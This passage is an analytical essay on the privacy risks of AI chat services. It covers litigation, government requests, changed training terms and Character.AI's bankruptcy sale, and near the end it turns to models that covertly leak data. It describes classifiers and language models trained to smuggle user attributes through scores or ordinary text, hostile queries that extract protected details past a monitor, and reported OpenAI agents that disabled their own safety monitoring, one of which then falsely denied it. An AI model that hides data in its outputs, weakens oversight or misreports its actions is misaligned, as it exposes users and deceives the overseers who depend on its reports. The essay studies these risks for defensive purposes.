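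OpenAI denies wrongdoing. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports OpenAI's claims that the news organizations want to avoid having to prove their case and that it has spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence. The 2025 agreement also refers to separate data tables that OpenAI created in response to the May order, so it evidently preserved some of the chats. OpenAI's chronology of the case, which runs to October 30, 2026, lists no decision on the sanctions request, though it mostly lists events that favor the company. Rijo reports that, as of November 2, the court had not ruled on the main question of whether copyright law allowed the copying.

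If the accusation is correct, OpenAI may have kept its deletion promise to some users by disobeying the court. Those users could not have known whether OpenAI had deleted their data. Lawyers in the case learned far more about OpenAI's handling of logs than they could have by testing ChatGPT's answers, because they could demand documents and question employees under oath. A user would need the same powers to prove that a provider had secretly copied their prompts. Court orders can therefore make a provider's misconduct easier to discover, although they also force it to disclose data.

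### What an AI provider can give up

Google could move Location History onto phones because a phone can record and display its owner's movements without a server. The most capable language models run in data centers, so their providers can't easily avoid receiving prompts, and the practical remedy is to stop storing them.

OpenAI's zero-retention customers already have this protection, and Apple's Private Cloud Compute is designed to delete each request after answering it. A consumer chatbot could do much the same and still offer a history if the app stored past conversations on the user's device and sent the current one back to the model with each new message. A 20,000-word conversation takes up about 120 KB, less than a rider uploads for a single ORide request.

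Providers still have reasons to keep logs. They use them to investigate abuse and fix faults, and OpenAI also uses consumers' chats to improve its models unless users opt out. Logs can also help users. Someone harmed by a chatbot may need the log to prove it, and a provider that keeps no logs avoids holding evidence against itself.

Retaining logs also exposes users to people they didn't consider when they decided to trust the provider. Even if a user is right that OpenAI has no interest in their medical questions and would lose business by misusing them, a newspaper's lawyers can ask for the logged questions in a dispute that has nothing to do with the user. A future government could ask for them under a law that doesn't exist yet. To judge the risk, the user would have to predict the interests of everyone who might obtain an order while the log exists.

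A zero-retention service isn't entirely safe from courts either. The May 2025 order covered data that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted, and OpenAI says it didn't cover prompts that were never stored. But a court might order a provider to start recording prompts. The provider would then have to change the service itself, and outsiders could detect that change only if they could check the software.

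### Requests from governments

Government requests to OpenAI have increased quickly. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for the first half of 2026, and its earlier reports cover the second halves of 2024 and 2025. Content requests are for what users and the model wrote, and non-content requests are for other information about an account.

| Requests received | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
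|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | 1 | 10 | 28 |
| Total | 71 | 309 | 794 |

The total grew about elevenfold in a year and a half. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, 146 of the 224 non-content requests, and one of the ten emergency requests.

These numbers are small for a company whose models more than a billion people use each week, and they don't suggest mass surveillance. But the table covers only requests from governments. It omits by far the largest disclosure, the 20 million conversations that OpenAI was ordered to give the news organizations in a private lawsuit. In April 2026, OpenAI published a separate procedure for lawyers who want user data in civil cases, in which it promises to notify users before disclosing anything, where this is legally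 possible and appropriate (OpenAI, 2026).

Anthropic states in its fourth report on government requests that it challenges requests that are too broad or legally defective. It also notifies the users concerned, except in emergencies or when it believes the law forbids notice. A user who knows about a request may be able to contest it. However, the provider cannot refuse a valid order, and it cannot warn the user if the law requires secrecy.

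### Reporting users to the police

Providers sometimes contact the authorities without a request. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they become aware of, though it doesn't require them to search for it. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such material. That is about 160 times the number of government requests it received.

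No comparable rule clearly applies to threats of violence. On September 21, 2026, British Columbia and a local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California over a school shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. They allege that the company flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but chose not to tell the police (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). No court has tested these claims. The case centers on a duty to warn, which no court has ever applied to an AI company.

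The province also wants the chats themselves. Its attorney general says OpenAI refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI's policy on government requests, in force since January 2026, allows disclosure only under valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. The attorney general has also asked Canada's federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (iNFOnews.ca, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat report*).

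The case for a duty to warn is strongest when a company has already noticed a specific danger. A therapist in California may have to act when a patient threatens an identifiable person, and a company that has read an equally clear threat probably shouldn't be free to ignore it. A duty to look for threats would be much harder to justify. Suppose 1,000 of a billion users are planning an attack, and a program flags 90% of them along with one in every 10,000 other users. It would flag 900 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of its reports would be correct. Human reviewers could remove many of the errors, but they would have to read innocent users' conversations to do it.

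A legal duty to look for threats would require providers to do the kind of reading that privacy engineers try to guard against. A provider that feared being sued for missing a warning would have reason to read more of its users' chats and keep them longer, while private inference would prevent it from looking at all. Limiting the duty to dangers a provider has noticed, as US law does for child abuse material, would allow private services, but it would also give providers that can read chats a reason not to look.

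## Commercial incentives: changed terms, a bankruptcy sale and a disputed discovery

Providers also have commercial reasons to use the chats they store. They can train models on them, use them to choose advertisements, or sell them along with the rest of the business. According to the reputation argument, a company will keep its promises because users would leave if it broke them. This holds only if the company can't rewrite the promises, expects to stay in business, and has users who can tell when it has broken them.

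### Rewriting the promise

According to Mireshghallah and Li (2025) in *Position*, Anthropic used to promise not to train models on people's chats unless they explicitly submitted the material. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on August 28, replaced this promise with a setting. If the user allows training, Anthropic may use new chats and coding sessions to improve its models and keeps them for five years. Otherwise, it still keeps them for 30 days.

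The change applies to the Free, Pro and Max plans, but not to businesses, schools, government agencies or developers who pay for access under commercial terms. It covers old chats only if the user resumes them, and Anthropic doesn't use deleted chats for future training. Anthropic moved the effective date from September 28 to October 8. After that, existing users had to choose a setting to keep using Claude, though they can change it later.

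Anthropic presents this as giving users a choice. EMARKETER notes that the switch was on by default, so someone who clicked through the pop-up without reading it agreed to training. Both descriptions are accurate. A pop-up that every user has to answer is much better than an unannounced change to a long legal document, but a company that wanted only deliberate consent could have had the switch off by default.

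Mireshghallah and Li also describe exceptions that apply whichever setting the user chooses. Anthropic can keep a conversation as feedback if the user gives it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and can keep the text for up to two years if its safety software flags a prompt.

Someone who has ten chats a day could have about 18,000 stored conversations if they are kept for five years, compared with 300 if they are kept for 30 days. A court could later demand all of them.

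None of this is a deviation, because the new terms allow it. The fear of being caught may encourage a company to change its terms. Suppose training on chats is worth 10 to a provider. If it trained on them secretly, it would have a 20% chance of being exposed and would lose 100 if it were, so the expected loss of 20 would deter it. If it instead asks permission in a pop-up and loses customers worth 4, it gains 6 overall. Both methods would put users' chats in the training data, but the pop-up gives users a chance to refuse.

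The law limits how companies can change their terms. The US Federal Trade Commission warned in February 2024 that quietly changing terms to allow new uses of data already collected could be unfair or deceptive. Anthropic gave prominent notice of its change and excluded old chats, so the change looks quite different from what the commission described.

EMARKETER reports that some people on Reddit were reconsidering Anthropic because of the change. But Mireshghallah and Li found that OpenAI, Google and xAI also trained on consumers' data by default in 2025. If every large competitor has similar terms, a company loses few customers by making a change like this.

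### Advertisements chosen from chats

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. The change took effect on December 16, except in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may then see hiking groups and advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about certain subjects, including health, religion and politics, to target advertising. The only way to opt out was to not use the assistant.

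OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, showing them only to adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. It matches them to the subject of the conversation and can also use earlier chats unless the user turns off personalization. OpenAI said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers or appear near sensitive subjects such as health, and that advertisers would receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

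Both companies can do all this without sending anyone's chats to an advertiser. Cryptographers design their systems to defeat this curiosity, but these terms allow it and an advertising business earns money from it.

Advertisements can also leak information even when the AI company keeps its promise not to share chats. Suppose a moving company could pay to reach people who have talked about leaving their spouse. It would not receive the conversations, but if it linked the advertisement to a web page used for nothing else, it would know something private about everyone who left a name there. The AI companies' lists of excluded subjects reduce this risk, but a question about apartments can reveal a separation without mentioning one.

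### Character.AI sells its platform

A company that changes its terms risks losing customers, but that risk matters much less to a company that is about to close. Character.AI let people chat with invented characters, and many users were teenagers who treated the characters as friends, therapists or romantic partners. Its operator, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026.

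The company wants to sell or license substantially all its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to the court's notice, which it published in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A sale on those terms is meant to keep the buyer from taking on old claims against the company.

Under American bankruptcy law, a company can't sell personal data in breach of its privacy policy unless an independent privacy ombudsman has examined the sale and the court approves it. But *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that Character.AI argued that its policy already allowed the transfer. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked for an ombudsman anyway, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. On October 30 the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it.

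A company can write a policy that lets it transfer data in a sale, and can do so years before it gets into trouble, when few users have reason to look for such a clause. Some Character.AI users may have relied on a different promise. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, cites a test by two consumer groups in which a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

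The states set nine conditions for handling the data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the 48-page draft contract the company offered bidders in November. The court could still add conditions when it approves the sale.

One bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that its owners set it up on November 13, the day before Character.AI chose its $10 million offer as the opening bid for the app and user data. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure, and the company named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

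A one-day-old company has no reputation to protect. Faust and colleagues raised the same problem with online identities that people can easily replace. Octave Advisors does have a reputation to protect, but without the judge's order, users would not have known whose reputation they were relying on.

Forty-two attorneys general tried to block the sale. They said the data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Harrison Dupré writes in a later article that the data also includes internet addresses, locations and risk scores.

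Character.ai announced on December 2 that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for its brand, website, apps and AI models with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay another $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete them around December 31.

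The company says this is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". User information moves with the platform so that people keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and the transfer excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. The distinction is fair because a buyer that wants to run the service needs users to stay, so it has some reason to treat them well, whereas a data broker would have almost none.

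The exclusion of minors has two weaknesses. It depends on the company knowing which users are minors, and a 14-year-old who gave a false age may be recorded as an adult. The buyer also gets the AI models, and if the company trained them on minors' chats, deleting the accounts would not undo that training. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models and whether the company had a right to the data.

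If about 19 million adult accounts change hands, the winning bid is at most $1.70 per account, and that price also covers the brand, the apps and the models. Many users would probably pay more than that to keep a year of intimate conversations from a stranger, but they took no part in the auction.

The case also shows why L, the loss that is supposed to deter misconduct, depends on a company's future. Suppose a company earns 10 a year and would lose all its future income if it misused its users' data. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each year, it can expect to earn 90 in total (9 next year, 8.1 the year after, and so on). If the chance is 50%, it can expect 10. A misuse that brought in 30 would leave the first company worse off and the second better off, even if discovery were certain. Once a company is bankrupt, its managers are also expected to raise as much as they reasonably can for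 its creditors, who have no particular reason to care what users think.

A user who wants to rely on a provider's reputation therefore has to judge whether the provider will stay in business for as long as its logs exist. Investors once valued Character.AI at more than a billion dollars.

### A discovery that looked familiar

Character.AI's sale took place in public, but users who suspect that a provider has secretly used their data may have no way to find out whether it did.

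Anthropic announced on September 23, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), that its AI agents had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases. They started with more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed these to 20 candidates for people to read about. One had a long series of evenly spaced repeats beside it, somewhat like those in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, notes that nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it will be useful.

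Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, recognized the pattern. He told the New York Times that his team had studied the enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). The team had not published its findings, but it regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

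He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he told CNN he can't show that it did. He thinks the search more likely relied on more existing knowledge and human guidance than the company's description suggests.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team can't see those transcripts. It also said its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. But Bot Mutiny points out that the technical report describes a second phase in which the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. That supports Mestre's point about human guidance but has no bearing on whether anyone used his chats.

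The resemblance could be innocent, because two groups studying the same systems often make the same discovery independently. Other scientists already knew the enzyme, the DNA was in databases, and one of Anthropic's agents wrote that it could see the repeats "by eye". Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that many researchers know about these systems.

The resemblance proves little by itself, because its strength as evidence depends on how hard the repeats were to find, which biologists could investigate. In a rough calculation, someone might initially think there is a 5% chance that Mestre's chats influenced the search, and that if they did, the agents had a 90% chance of reporting the repeats. If the agents had a 50% chance of reporting them without that influence, the announcement should raise the suspicion from 5% to about 9%. If they had only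 a 1% chance, the suspicion should rise to about 83%.

The change of terms makes Anthropic's denial harder for outsiders to assess. Before the change, training on an ordinary user's chats would have broken a public promise. Now Anthropic may train on them if the user allows it. Recul writes that Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account. If that was a consumer account, a setting determined whether Anthropic was allowed to train on the drafts. Permission would not be evidence that Anthropic used them, and Anthropic has stated that it didn't.

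### What could settle the question

The most direct evidence is in Anthropic's records. A list of the training data would show whether it included Mestre's chats, access logs would show whether the biology team had opened them, and the agents' saved work would show what led the agents to the repeats. An outside assessor could examine these records and publish only the conclusion.

Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's team shared its work. If that model also found the repeats, the chats would not have been necessary for the discovery. If it didn't find them, the result would be harder to interpret, because an older model may be worse at biology and the agents may choose different candidates each time.

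Users have two kinds of test they can try without the company's help, and both have serious limits.

The first uses planted marker text, often called a canary. Carlini and colleagues developed the idea in *The Secret Sharer* (2019) to measure how much a language model memorizes. A research team that wanted to find out whether a provider trains on its chats could do this:

1. The team writes 1,000 nonsense sentences of the same form, such as "Freezer 7 holds sample 48213", each with a different random number. It picks one at random and publishes a hash of the list and the choice, so that it can't change either later.
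2. It includes the chosen sentence in its chats and keeps the other 999 private.
3. When the provider releases a new model, the team measures how probable the model considers each sentence.
4. If the provider did not train on the chats, the planted sentence is equally likely to be in any of the 1,000 positions. It then has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first.

This design is attractive because its rate of false alarms is known. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that most other tests lack a known rate, because nobody can get an otherwise identical model that never saw the disputed text. The published hash also lets other people check the result, much like Asharov and Orlandi's certificates of cheating.

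But a model may not memorize the marker. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus and colleagues inserted artificial passages into books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. Medium-length passages went undetected even when they appeared 100 times. With 100-token passages that appeared 1,000 times, the test ranked a planted passage above an unplanted one about 75% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The test might work better on larger models, which memorize more, but few biologists would paste the same meaningless text into their chats 1,000 times.

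A provider can also defeat the test unintentionally. Anthropic says it filters or obscures sensitive data before training, which could remove a strange sentence about a freezer but leave a clear description of the repeats. Commercial chatbots usually return only text, not the probability of a sentence the user supplies, so the team might have to test whether the model completes the marker. The team must also plant the marker before the provider collects the data, so the test can't be used on chats from a year ago.

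The second kind, a membership inference test, needs no preparation. It looks for signs that a model was trained on a given text, typically by checking whether the model predicts that text unusually well. Duan, Suri and colleagues tried five such tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters (*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024). In most settings, the tests did barely better than guessing. The models had been trained on most of the text only about once, and new text often shares many phrases with the training data. Some apparent successes came from comparing older texts with newer ones, so the tests were detecting differences in date rather than whether a text was in the training data.

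Many weak results can add up to a strong one. Suppose a test flags 60% of the chats that a model has trained on and 40% of those it hasn't. One flagged chat means little, but out of 500 chats the test would flag about 300 if the provider used them and 200 if it didn't, and chance would rarely move either number by more than 30. The 40% has to be measured on similar chats that the provider certainly didn't use. If the team compared its notes on viral enzymes with ordinary conversations, the test might flag the notes simply because the model had trained on published papers about related enzymes.

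Both kinds of test can detect only training. If an employee had read the chats and suggested where the agents should look, the model would show no trace of it.

### Suspicion without proof

Mestre has stopped using Claude despite Anthropic's denial, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. If the denial is true, Anthropic has lost a customer and some goodwill over something it didn't do, while a company that secretly trained on another scientist's chats but never announced a similar discovery would have lost neither.

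False suspicion weakens deterrence as well as being unfair. If φ is the chance that an honest company gets the blame anyway, honesty already costs it an expected φL. Cheating raises the expected loss only from φL to εL, so the condition for deterrence becomes

(ε − φ)L > G

Suppose being blamed for cheating would cost a company 100 and cheating would earn it 10. A 30% chance of blame is enough to deter cheating if honest companies are never blamed. But if an honest company has a 25% chance of being blamed, cheating adds only 5 to the expected loss, and the company does better by cheating. Aumann and Lindell avoid this problem by requiring that their protocols almost never accuse an honest party. Newspapers and customers can't offer a similar guarantee, since they often have to judge from a resemblance and the company's denial.

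An honest provider can reduce φ by making its records easier to check. If Anthropic's account of the dispute is correct, an independent examination of the training data would benefit the company, and a reader could reasonably give its denial more weight if it arranged one.

### Pressure in the other direction

Companies sometimes have strong commercial reasons to protect data. The most important probably come from business customers, such as the banks that restricted ChatGPT. Anthropic excluded business customers from the 2025 change, and Mireshghallah and Li note that OpenAI doesn't train on its enterprise customers' data by default. GDA's *Anthropic dará a clientes maior controle de dados*, an August 2026 report from the Brazilian newspaper O Globo, says Anthropic was considering giving its customers more control over their data.

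This pressure helps consumers only indirectly. A provider can offer banks strict terms and everyone else loose ones, and Mireshghallah and Li object that people who can't afford better plans give up their data instead. But if a provider secretly broke even its loose terms, the banks would have reason to doubt their own contracts. Business customers may therefore do more to prevent secret breaches than to prevent unpopular changes made openly.

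Regulators can fine a company even when its customers stay. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 for violating European privacy law. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times what the company had earned in Italy during the relevant period, and said it would appeal. European law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual revenue, which could exceed the gain from many kinds of misuse, but a regulator can't collect much from a company that has run out of money. Regulators can also demand internal documents, so they may detect violations that no user could.

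Some providers compete on privacy. Apple uses it to sell phones, and the encrypted-email company Proton offers a chatbot, Lumo, that it says keeps no logs. A privacy scandal would hurt such a company more than most, because it would remove the main reason to choose its product.

But customers will pay extra for privacy only if they believe they are getting it. Suppose people would pay $20 a month for a chatbot that deletes their prompts and $10 for one that keeps them. If they can't tell them apart and think half of providers are honest, they will pay about $15. At that price, an honest provider whose service costs $16 a month to run would lose money, while one that secretly kept the prompts and profited from them could survive. Remote attestation and published software, as in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, let an honest provider show customers what it does with their prompts and charge closer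 to $20.

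## When the party handling the data is a model

Attestation can show customers which software handles their prompts, but in an AI service that software includes a model, and nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will behave. The reputation argument, already hard to apply to companies, is even harder to apply to a model because it has no customers to lose.

How much this matters depends on the model's role. The model may only process a user's data and return a result. It may be a neutral go-between chosen by two parties who distrust each other. Or it may run part of the provider's own operations, including the software that stores users' chats.

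### A classifier that reveals more than its answer

A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories and gives each category a score. A photo app might use one to detect smiles. To protect privacy, engineers often suggest running the classifier on the user's phone, or on encrypted data, and sending the company only the score. In *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (2021), Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz showed that this may not be enough, because whoever trains the classifier can make the score reveal something else about the user.

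The answer "smiling" or "not smiling" takes one bit, but a score between 0 and 1 can carry more information. In the simplest design, the company trains one classifier for smiling and another for sex. It rounds both outputs to 0 or 1, then adds 0.8 times the first to 0.2 times the second. If 1 means "smiling" and "male", the score is 0 for an unsmiling woman, 0.2 for an unsmiling man, 0.8 for a smiling woman and 1 for a smiling man. Anyone who treats a score above 0.5 as a smile gets the right answer, and the company can also tell the person's sex from the same score.

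A user who inspected this classifier would find two models inside it. Malekzadeh and colleagues therefore also trained single networks of an ordinary design to express the hidden attribute through their confidence. A smiling woman might get 0.95 and a smiling man 0.75, both of which count as smiles. Training minimizes

β₁E + β₂H for women, and β₁E − β₂H for men

where E is the error about the smile and H is the uncertainty (entropy) of the score, which is 0.29 bits for 0.95 and 0.81 bits for 0.75. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much accuracy the company will give up for the secret. A more general method trains a second, small network at the same time to decode the scores.

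They tested both methods on a collection of more than 200,000 photos of celebrities:

| Classifier | Correct about smiling | Sex correctly inferred from the output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 68.2% |
| Trained to leak through one score | 91.7% | 94.2% |
| Trained to leak through its raw outputs | 92.4% | 97.2% |

The raw outputs are the numbers that the network produces before it converts them to probabilities. The smile detector revealed a person's sex almost as reliably as a classifier trained only to recognize sex, which was right 97.7% of the time. The ordinary classifier revealed little beyond what someone could guess from the mix of men and women in the photos. In these tests, the leak therefore came from deliberate training and was not a side effect of detecting smiles.

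Users would have trouble defending themselves. Deleting up to half of a network's weights did not reliably remove the leak. Malekzadeh and colleagues also had a user train a smaller classifier on the user's own photos to imitate the suspect one, but its scores still revealed sex 91.6% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the original. An examiner could test for a leak but would have to guess which attribute to check. Sending only the word "smiling" instead of the score would reveal much less to the company, though some services need the score, for example to combine it with other evidence.

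Under Paverd and colleagues' definition, a company could do all this and still count as honest but curious. It receives only the messages it is entitled to, and the classifier computes the function specified in the protocol. The company acted dishonestly earlier, when it trained the classifier. Neither a simulation proof nor attestation would expose the leak, because the score is the prescribed output and the classifier is the agreed one.

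### From scores to text

Malekzadeh and Gündüz soon extended this line of research in *Vicious Classifiers* (2022). They trained models whose outputs let a server reconstruct the user's input itself, with accuracy on the stated task close to that of an honest server's model.

A language model's output can carry far more information than a score. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) showed that someone who tampers with a language model can make it pass on secrets from its context in ordinary-looking text. In *Synthesis Smuggling*, Galada, Shastri and Ray Choudhury (2026) trained two models to infer a user's gender or age group and hide it in their replies, and recovered the right label in 87% to 98% of simulated conversations. Both are research demonstrations, not evidence that any provider does this.

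Language models can also leak information without anyone having trained them to. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second model then saw two stories and had to pick the one written with that secret. For five of the seven models tested, the second model picked correctly 64% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, although the word never appeared in the stories. When the secret was "violin", one model described a stringed instrument with a warm amber glow.

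Under stricter instructions, models mostly still leaked the secret, but by writing about its opposite. One model, told to avoid anything associated with "patience", wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and speeds off in his car. Most models avoided the secret so strongly that the guesser chose the wrong story more often than chance, so someone who reversed its choices could still learn something. Larger models leaked more than small ones in the two model families that Holtzman and West compared.

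Short jokes leaked nothing. One model told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. A secret can influence hundreds of small choices in a story but hardly any in a stock joke. This is a good reason to keep outputs narrow wherever a task allows, and a reason to worry about an agent that knows Carol is pregnant and writes a long, chatty dinner invitation.

Filtering the text is a weaker remedy. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) reports an experiment in which the researchers kept only outputs that contained neither a secret PIN nor anything close to it. Together, the remaining outputs still identified the PIN.

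### A model as a neutral go-between

Two parties who need an answer that depends on both their secrets could give those secrets to someone they both trust. If there is no such person, they can use cryptography, as the two companies did when they compared bids with a garbled circuit. But they first have to write the question as a circuit, and nobody knows how to do that for a question like "Are our research projects too similar?"

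In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) suggest using a model as the trusted third party, an approach they call Trusted Capable Model Environments. The model runs in isolation, keeps no memory of earlier uses, and can receive and release only what the parties have agreed on.

One of their examples is an audit. A regulator wants to know whether a company stores its users' private data safely, and the company doesn't want outsiders to see its code. They could proceed like this:

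1. The regulator and the company agree on a model and a prompt, which tells the model to answer YES only if a breach of the stored data would endanger customers.
2. They restrict the output to two words, YES and NO.
3. Each checks that the environment contains the agreed model, prompt and restrictions.
4. The company gives the model access to its code and database, without letting it change anything.
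5. If the answer is YES, both of them are told. The environment then erases its working data.

A one-word answer carries at most one bit, so even a model trained to leak data could reveal very little in it. This makes asking for one-word answers much safer than letting the model write a report. The regulator and the company would still have to limit the number of questions, because one-bit answers add up, as they do in a selective-failure attack.

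An environment like this could ask whether an AI provider really deletes the chats it promises to delete, without an outside assessor having to read any of them. Everyone involved would have to trust several things:

- The hardware keeps everybody out, including whoever operates the machine.
- Nothing enters or leaves except what the agreed rules allow.
- The model retains nothing after each use.
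- The model is good enough at the task and has no hidden flaws or backdoors.
- The parties can verify which model, prompt and restrictions are in use.

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that current technology achieves these only partially. Their main argument is that the kind of trust changes. Parties who use a stateless model instead of a human intermediary rely on a design that gives the model little opportunity to reveal their secrets, rather than on a promise not to reveal them. The intermediary's reputation would then matter much less, because there would be less need to deter it from revealing secrets.

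### Objections to the go-between

The guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography. A proof about private information retrieval rests on a precise mathematical assumption, but nobody can prove that the model answers the question correctly, because "endanger customers" has no precise meaning. Shumailov and colleagues consider this limitation partly inherent.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested whether a model was capable enough. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash small networks of colored points and asked whether any two connected points had the same color. The model was right only 35% of the time. That figure is badly out of date, since it comes from a 2024 model and AI systems now prove famous mathematical conjectures. But they also noticed that the models they tried were better at writing code for the check than at doing it themselves, so using ordinary software for the precise parts of a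 task still seems sensible.

The company supplies the evidence, and a better model would not fix that problem. Attestation can show that the environment ran the agreed model, but not that the code the model examined is the code on the company's servers. The company might also write comments in its code that steer the model towards answering NO. Full verification generally requires a model with public weights, so the company could test comments on its own copy until it found wording that worked.

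The narrow answer also leaves a wrongly flagged company with no reasoning to dispute. Suppose regulators audit 1,000 companies, of which 50 store data unsafely, and the model catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would produce 45 correct YES answers and about 48 false ones. If a false YES became public, the company's reputation would suffer for something it hadn't done. It would be better to treat a YES as grounds for a human inspection than as a verdict.

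### A first working version

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built a version of this idea using trusted execution environments. In one of their examples, Alice holds a patient's medical notes and Bob wants to know whether the symptoms suggest stable angina. Bob should get an answer without seeing the sensitive details in the notes.

Even if the computation is hidden, Bob could ask a question designed to make the model repeat the notes. Duddu and He tested three models on a similar task with ordinary documents. Two revealed protected details in response to every hostile query, and the third did so 57% of the time. Duddu and He trained the models to resist such queries and added a monitor (a second model that checks each answer) and a rewriting step that removes any sensitive details the monitor finds. Word-for-word leaks from hostile queries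 then fell to about 1%. Across their three applications, the protected systems leaked between 0% and 5% of the time.

These results are encouraging, but a hostile questioner can try more than once. If each query has an independent 3% chance of success, 50 queries have a 78% chance of extracting something. Cryptographic checks like those in VeriSimplePIR leave a cheater far less chance. Duddu and He also exclude side-channel attacks and count only leaks of details that their software had identified as sensitive, so the true rate may be higher.

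The protection is slow but probably tolerable for occasional questions. An answer that takes two or three seconds without the monitor takes ten to twelve with it, and about 40 seconds if it has to be rewritten.

Duddu and He chose a monitor from a different company than the models it supervised, to avoid bias. But they used the same model, Qwen3-8B, both as the monitor and as the judge of whether any disguised leaks remained, so the judge might miss the same leaks the monitor missed. Their count of word-for-word leaks doesn't have this problem, because it uses simple text matching.

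### Models that run part of the company

Models that work inside an AI company have much more freedom than a go-between that answers a narrow question and retains nothing. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate depends on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

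The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of how well Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Infobae reported in October that, according to a securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September.

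None of these figures is about users' data. But models presumably also write much of the software that stores chats, deletes them and controls who can open them.

In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents went too far in trying to finish their work. OpenAI added that it had no satisfying explanation.

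If OpenAI's reading is right, these agents were almost the reverse of honest but curious, because they did things they were not supposed to do but were not trying to learn anyone's secrets. An agent that removes a safeguard to finish a job faster can still expose users' data just as thoroughly as one that sets out to read it.

The false denial also matters because it can make detection less likely. A manager who relied on the agent's account would have concluded that nothing was wrong. Investigators need records that the agent can't alter, and OpenAI's cases concerned the systems meant to provide those records.

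An earlier incident at OpenAI shows how an agent can disclose information by following the wrong instruction. IT Brief New Zealand reports that a model working on a public benchmark was told to share its results only in Slack, the company's internal chat. It followed the benchmark's public instructions instead and posted the results openly. The results were a technical improvement, not personal data, but an agent with access to customers' files could make the same kind of mistake.

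### Can reputation deter a model?

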